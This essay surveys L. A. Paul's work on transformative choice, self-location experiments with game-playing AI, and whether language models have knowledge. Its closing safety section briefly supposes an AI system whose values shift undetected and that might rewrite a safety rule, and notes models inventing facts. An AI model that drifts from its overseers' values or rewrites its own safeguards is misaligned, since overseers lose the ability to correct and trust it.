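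This is a good answer, and it largely defeats the claim that an unknown value makes calculation impossible, but Paul hasn't given up that claim. In *Transformative Experience* (2015), her replies to Pettigrew, Barnes and John Campbell, she discussed the possibility that some values are undefined. If they are, nobody can assign probabilities to their possible sizes, because there is no value to measure. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) still described "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value" of the experience.

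Pettigrew has less success with changing preferences, as he more or less admits. He proposes that people take a weighted sum of the values an outcome has for their selves at different times. In the table, remaining childless is worth 60 to the woman now and later, because her preferences stay the same if she does. Having a child is worth 40 to her now and 80 to the parent she would become. She should remain childless if she gives her present self more than half the weight, and have the child if she gives it less.

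The result therefore depends on the weights, which the formula doesn't supply. Pettigrew sees a case for giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one. A left-wing voter could then discount the views of a right-wing future self. But the same rule would let people dismiss parenthood just because they aren't parents yet, which he thinks would be a mistake. Asking which preferences they would prefer to have doesn't settle the matter, because those higher-order preferences can change too.

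### How new is a new experience?

Other critics think people know more beforehand than Paul allows. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about an experience are enough for a rational choice. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that people can often estimate how desirable they would find a new experience from its partial resemblances to familiar ones. Paul answered her critics in *Transformative Choice* (2015), which takes up more than seventy pages of the same journal.

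Bykvist points out a concession in the book's afterword, where Paul says it is more plausible that only some features of an experience determine its value to a person. If so, people don't need to know what parenthood is like in every detail. Bykvist suggests that it may be enough to have lost sleep, loved someone and devoted oneself to a vulnerable person. He finds it "very unclear how much is left" of the original argument.

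Paul can still argue that the intensity is new. She points to the hormonal changes in new mothers and fathers, which babysitting doesn't cause. But most adults have already felt much of what parents describe, whereas Mary has never seen any color. The argument is therefore stronger for becoming a vampire or gaining a new sense than for having a child, its best-known example.

Bykvist also makes an objection that doesn't depend on resemblance. If an experience is valuable to people because they like it, they need to know only whether they will like it, and how much. A tourist could know that vampires enjoy their lives without knowing what the enjoyment is like. Paul's argument then has to rely more on its other half, about changes in values, since the tourist may not want to become someone who enjoys such things. Bykvist agrees that changes in people's deepest values are the real source of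 trouble.

### Choosing to find out

Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover what life as a parent is like, rather than whether it will be good. In the book, she treats this discovery, which she calls revelation, as valuable in itself, whether or not the experience turns out to be pleasant. A person can then compare the value of finding out with the value of life as it is.

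In the 2025 interview, she described the choice as whether to "discover that new way of living", with the suffering it almost always involves. She said few people liked this view, but she hadn't come across anything better. The view also applies to choices between several unfamiliar lives, such as raising children, traveling the world or devoting oneself to research, where people can ask which life they most want to find out about.

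This works well for Vegemite. A curious visitor can try it to find out what it tastes like, and loses little if it's disgusting. Parenthood is harder, because a bad outcome could last for decades and affects a child as well. Ferriss suggested that valuing discovery would bias people toward choosing transformative experiences. Paul replied that transformation can be terrible, and gave the example of the philosopher Paul Sagar, who became quadriplegic after a climbing accident and has written about learning to live with so little control over his life. She thinks it is reasonable to turn a transformative experience down.

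She added that people should consider the leap only if they have evidence of a very high chance that the new life will be "at least pretty good". This condition deals with accidents, but the evidence has to come from other people. If their reports can show that a life will probably be good, they also give a rough idea of its value, which is all Pettigrew's method requires. Paul might answer that evidence can rule out bad options without showing which of the rest to choose. That position is sensible but more modest than the claim that people can't assign even approximate values beforehand.

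Bykvist objects more simply that he doesn't care about discovering what experiences are like, and neither do many other people. Some of them want children anyway, and the proposal gives them no way to decide. In his *New York Times* column, David Brooks objected that Paul had focused on personal desires at the expense of becoming a better person. Paul had deliberately left morality aside, and *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* allows that it may need to play a larger role in the choice.

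### Experiments and a book in progress

Paul's critics often appeal to evidence about how people actually choose, and she has since helped to gather some. In 2019 she and three co-authors published a conference paper on the social and psychological factors that lead people to seek transformative experiences. In a 2020 commentary, "Whose Preferences?", she applied the problem to advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they later develop dementia. As with the prospective parent, the person who makes the choice and the person who lives with it may want different things.

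Paul lists two journal articles from 2024 on different parts of the decision problem. In one, she, Joan Ongchoco, Isaac Davis and Julian Jara-Ettinger proposed a computational framework for formalizing epistemically transformative experiences. A formal test of when new experience brings new knowledge could help with the dispute over parenthood, in which both sides have relied on analogies with Mary and Marmite.

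With Yoonseo Zoh and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, Paul examined how evaluability bias, the tendency to give more weight to things that are easy to evaluate, affects transformative decisions. In her *New Yorker* profile of Paul, the journalist Alice Gregory wrote that when she thought about having a child, she could easily picture having less time, sleep and money, but found the best parts "quite literally inconceivable". Evaluability bias could lead someone in her position to decide against a child because the drawbacks are easier to imagine, even if the benefits are greater.

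*Replacing Yourself* was still unfinished in June 2026, according to the biography on Paul's website. The book covers the fear of mental corruption, a subject close to that of her 2021 paper "The Paradox of Empathy", which she discussed with Ferriss. An atheist who tries to see the world as a believer does may fear coming to believe, and the believer may fear losing faith. Paul thinks both fears are reasonable, because fully understanding the other person might require each to become someone they don't now want to be.

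## What language models know, and Paul's views on AI

Paul came to artificial intelligence through the question of how a thinker locates itself in the world. People do this so easily that they rarely notice it. Anyone who wonders whether to become a parent, for example, already knows which person would be the parent. But even an accurate map of a shopping center is useless to visitors who can't find their own position on it. Paul's Vatican talk of December 2016 was titled "Who am I? Artificial Intelligence and the Self", and she lists the written version as "Who am I? The immersed first personal view". She also lists a project, "Reverse engineering a self", with the cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman, Julian De Freitas and Joshua Tenenbaum.

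### Finding oneself in a video game

The four of them and two other colleagues turned the question into an experiment in a 2022 working paper, *What Would It Mean for a Machine to Have a Self?* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues). They start from a minimal notion of a self, which an agent has if it represents its own body at a place and time and tags that body as the one taking the actions. The agent has to work out which body to tag, and do so again whenever the situation changes, which they call self-orienting.

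Suppose a screen shows four identical squares, and a player controls one of them without knowing which. If the player presses the left key and two squares move left, the player can rule out the other two. Another key press may show which of the remaining two is the player's, and then the player can head for the goal. An ideal player wastes no moves identifying the right square or steering the wrong one.

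The researchers built several simple games in which players had to identify themselves among several candidates. In the published study, *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), the 124 human players were nearly optimal. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks to learn by trial and error from rewards, were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complicated video games. This is probably because such an algorithm can learn which key presses earn points without representing which figure it is, and what it has learned fails when the figures change places. In the working paper, the researchers recommend self-orienting as a target for engineers who want flexible agents.

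In *The computational self*, a talk on the same research, Paul connects the games with thinking for oneself. To solve an unexpected problem, people have to work out which environments they could be in, locate themselves in the right one, and frame the problem from there. She and her collaborators compare this with what they call the avatar problem (an avatar is the figure a player controls).

The result concerned one family of algorithms, and newer systems of a different kind can work out which object they control at least some of the time. *Reason to Play* (2026) includes a case study of DeepSeek V3.2, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, playing a version of the game Zelda. The prompt gave the available actions and the answer format, but not the rules. The model's first stretch of reasoning was 12,115 characters long, mostly about which of the colored objects,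 if any, it controlled. It considered what each candidate would be able to do, moved up, and used what happened to confirm its guess. A single run doesn't show that the model is as efficient as the people in the 2023 study, but it did solve the sort of problem that the earlier algorithms handled badly.

### Two kinds of knowledge

A system could know a great deal without knowing which figure on a screen it is. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the Yale psychologist Ilker Yildirim and Paul took up the more general question of what large language models (LLMs) know. The article appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024.

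Most people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball, even if nobody has told them. They can picture the box sliding off. Yildirim and Paul say that people do this with a world model, a representation that preserves the causal and spatial structure of what it represents. They call knowledge "worldly" when someone has it by using a world model to grasp what a statement is about. They think this is the kind of knowledge philosophers have usually tried to analyze when they say that knowing something requires a true belief with a good basis.

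Instrumental knowledge is knowledge a system has by virtue of its ability to perform tasks. Yildirim and Paul accept that LLMs have it and explain how training could produce it. An LLM learns to predict the next piece of text, and a good prediction often depends on recognizing the task involved. A summary usually follows "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), for example, and a French sentence beside an English one suggests a translation.

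Such a system needn't know much about the world. Machine translation improved mostly through statistics about how words and phrases line up across languages, with little attempt to represent what the sentences describe. Still, Yildirim and Paul think LLMs have more than a command of grammar. They doubt that everything else comes from fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer people, because these methods may leave most of the network unchanged, and an untuned model can sometimes do as well as a fine-tuned one after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

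To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of knowledge, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which is easier, balancing a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It gave the right answer all ten times. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The options came in the same order both times, so order can't explain the change. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model was comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works for common phrases but less well for rare ones.

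This test used one pair of questions with ten tries at each, so it was more an illustration than an experiment, and it describes a model from 2023. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that leading LLMs have since matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. They also warn that a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons, for example because the questions were in its training data. Rewording a question to see whether the answer changes is still a good check.

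### From predicting text to modeling the world

Yildirim and Paul then ask whether training on text alone could also give a model some worldly knowledge. They argue that it could, because the model has to compress its training text. An LLM has billions of adjustable weights, but too few to memorize the text, so it has to store the text's regularities in a shorter form. Sometimes the shortest form is a description of whatever produced the data. The law by which a dropped ball falls takes less room to store than a long table of the ball's heights, and it also gives the heights missing from the table. People write about a world of objects, places and other people, so a model that compressed their writing well enough might recover some of that world's structure.

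It also might not, because there are many ways to compress the same data. Yildirim and Paul say that the idea involves "a leap of faith", and they look for evidence in cases where researchers know exactly what produced the data.

Their main example is Othello, a game in which players capture each other's discs on a 64-square board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the move sequences of games made up of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of every square (black, white or empty) from the activity inside the network. In a follow-up study, Neel Nanda showed that a simple linear decoder could do this.

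Reading the board out of the network doesn't prove that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner stress that, in general, information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. Li and colleagues tested whether the model used the board by changing the board state inside it, as if a disc had flipped. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This makes the Othello study much better evidence than the model's correct moves alone.

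Yildirim and Paul give three reasons for caution about extending the result to ordinary LLMs:

- The model needed more than a million training examples for one small game, and even the internet may not contain enough text to cover the real world as densely.
- Othello comes in neat pieces, so each square can have its own symbol. Most of what people write about doesn't divide up this way.
- A world model recovered through text prediction might take a lot of computation to use.

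Models trained on ordinary text gave weaker results. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of color words with the distances between those colors in a standard map of human color perception. The correlation was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave larger models a few examples from one hue, such as red, and found that the models generalized to the rest of the color space better than chance. Yildirim and Paul expected the match to improve with bigger models. But they thought the weak results were revealing, because color space has only three dimensions and people write about color all the time, while physical objects and their movements are far more complicated.

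Yildirim and Paul propose that LLMs acquire as much worldly knowledge as their training tasks make worthwhile. They take the idea from research on human thinking. People need only a rough mental simulation to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but a detailed one to predict its exact path. Mark Ho and colleagues modeled how people plan a route through a maze by representing only some of the walls, chosen so that the plan still works. Yildirim and Paul think training may produce a similar trade-off inside an LLM, between the resources a world model uses and the need to do well at common tasks. Nobody chooses this trade-off, and it is hard to inspect after training.

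This proposal fits the evidence but doesn't yet explain much of it. Researchers can test its prediction that LLMs will do worse on physical questions that need fine detail and seldom come up in text. To explain a particular failure, though, they would need an independent measure of the resources the world model requires. Otherwise, they could explain any failure by saying that worldly knowledge required too many resources.

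### The map and the abacus

In a 2024 letter to the journal, *LLMs don't know anything*, the philosophers Goddu, Noë and Thompson rejected the whole project. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The people who make and use these tools have the knowledge. They argue that LLMs are tools too, with no tasks of their own, only ours, and that their answers are true and relevant only by our standards.

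They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists ordinarily use it for what animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat finds that pressing a lever brings food. This knowledge supports intervention, because the rat can press the lever when it wants food. Predicting the next word does not involve acting to see what happens.

Someone who sees colored light on a wall change repeatedly from green to yellow to red can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colors, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues say that prediction from any number of observations cannot supply the notion of making something happen. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire this notion from experience of their own and other people's goal-directed actions. Yildirim and Paul had admitted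 to one leap of faith, but Goddu and colleagues count three: that a model can turn into the thing it models, that statistics about tokens can yield causal knowledge, and that an LLM is an agent.

Yildirim and Paul replied in the same journal later that year, in a two-page response subtitled "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". The subtitle fits their original article, which suggested that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge and described the arrival of LLMs as a "Kuhnian moment", when a basic concept changes. The complaint about the name is fair, but it doesn't affect their definition, which is based on a system's abilities and doesn't require the system to have goals of its own.

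Goddu and colleagues claim too much about causes. A system can easily predict three repeating colors without modeling the traffic light that produces them, but a model of the light would help if the system also had to account for power cuts and drawn curtains. Text contains many reports of what happened when somebody did something. The letter also leaves out the Othello experiment, in which a system trained only to predict moves came to represent the board and use that representation. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a system can only predict tokens because it was trained to predict them, since the training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does.

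An LLM that plays a game can also do more than predict. In the *Reason to Play* case study, DeepSeek V3.2 acted to find out which object its action would move. This is close to the "difference-making" knowledge that Goddu and colleagues say LLMs can't have, and to the dependence of effects on causes, which Paul had studied since graduate school. Goddu and colleagues could still reply that people had set up the game and wanted it played.

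The map is a harder example for Yildirim and Paul. They define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents, and a good road map does that. If the map knows nothing, an accurate internal model isn't enough for knowledge. Yildirim and Paul can say that worldly knowledge also requires the subject to use the model, which a map doesn't do. But a car's navigation system uses its map to plan routes and to correct them after a wrong turn, and many people would hesitate to say that it knows the way home. Knowledge seems to require something more, which Goddu and colleagues say is being an agent with needs and purposes, though they assert this more than they argue for it.

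So their letter gives a good reason to doubt that a world model is sufficient for knowledge, but a poor reason to think that prediction could never produce a world model. The evidence in Yildirim and Paul's article shows that prediction can produce one in a small, tidy domain, but not how much of the physical world an LLM trained on ordinary text represents.

### A place for machines among the animals

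Paul continued on her own with a lecture to neuroscientists, *What Does a Large Language Model Know?* (2024). She suggested that an LLM realizes a certain type of mind with a certain type of knowledge, and asked how people could infer that the knowledge is there. "Knowledge in Animals and Machines" followed in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. Her curriculum vitae had listed it as "Instrumental knowledge in animals and machines".

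In the 2026 paper, she sets out a taxonomy of knowledge that runs from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with some 300 neurons, to human beings. LLMs don't fit into it. They are awkward to place because they can discuss almost any subject but learned most of what they can say from text, while the worm, which can't state anything, senses its surroundings and moves toward food. Paul reworks the traditional conditions on knowledge, which are truth, belief and justification, so that LLMs can meet them.

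Truth is probably the easiest of these. In 2023 she and Yildirim had already restricted instrumental knowledge to true propositions, so an LLM that invents a court case doesn't know that the case exists, even if it describes the case fluently.

Justification is harder, because an LLM may not have reasons for an answer in the way a person does. One option is to require reliability instead, but GPT-4 was perfectly reliable when asked about balls and boxes and mostly wrong when asked about spheres and cubes. Whether it counted as reliable about the physical fact depends on how many phrasings of the question the standard covers. A strict standard would bring instrumental knowledge closer to worldly knowledge, since someone with a working model of the objects isn't misled by a synonym.

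Belief is likely to cause the most disagreement. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* contrasts two approaches, associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor. For Dennett, roughly, a system has beliefs if we can make good sense of its behavior by treating it as having them. Fodor thinks beliefs are particular internal states, which a system could lack even if it behaved as though it had beliefs. On one demanding account of this second kind, beliefs form automatically, grow stronger if left alone, and make people uncomfortable when evidence contradicts them. LLMs are unlikely to meet these conditions, but the conditions describe human psychology, and it isn't obvious that every knower must meet them.

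If Paul can revise all three conditions, her conclusion that LLMs know things is partly a proposal about how to use the word "know". Philosophers can reasonably make such proposals if the new concept is useful. Instrumental knowledge is already somewhat useful, because it leads researchers to expect good answers on familiar tasks and odd failures when the wording or the physics is unusual. The concept also has to exclude the abacus, which performs one task very well. The 2023 definition excludes it by requiring success across a wide range of tasks, which makes the difference between an abacus and an LLM partly a matter of degree.

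### Safety and changing values

Whether an LLM knows or understands things also matters for what people are willing to let it do. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues note that people base claims about machines' safety on evidence of what the machines understand. Yildirim and Paul end their article with a short discussion of safety. They want AI systems to be truthful and in line with human values, and they worry that LLMs are black boxes that make things up and whose behavior engineers can't program directly.

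Yildirim and Paul recommend building explicit world models into AI systems. Suppose a kitchen robot has an internal model that lists the position and temperature of each object and person in the room. An engineer can check whether the model contains the child by the stove, and can add a rule that the robot must never carry a hot pan within a meter of a child. Nobody can write such a rule directly into an ordinary LLM, because the child may correspond to a pattern spread over thousands of numbers. Yildirim and Paul mention several ways to build in explicit models, including combining an LLM with a separate world model and using neural networks that people can program directly.

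The proposal works best for physical dangers, because a rule like "Don't manipulate people" is much harder to write as a limit on objects and positions. And if coarse knowledge is good enough for most tasks, as they argue, a company has little commercial reason to pay for a detailed world model that mainly makes its system easier to inspect.

Citing Paul's work on transformative experience, Yildirim and Paul also warn that an AI system's values might change unexpectedly. The system's developers are better placed than a prospective parent in one respect, because their own values don't change with the system's and they can use them to judge its new ones. But it is hard for them to find out that the system's values have changed. An inspectable world model would help only indirectly, since developers could learn from it what the system takes the world to be like, but not what the system is trying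 to achieve. The rule about the hot pan would still protect the child if the robot's aims shifted, as long as the robot couldn't rewrite the rule.

Paul has served on Yale's AI task force, whose work includes setting out a strategic vision for the university's use of AI.
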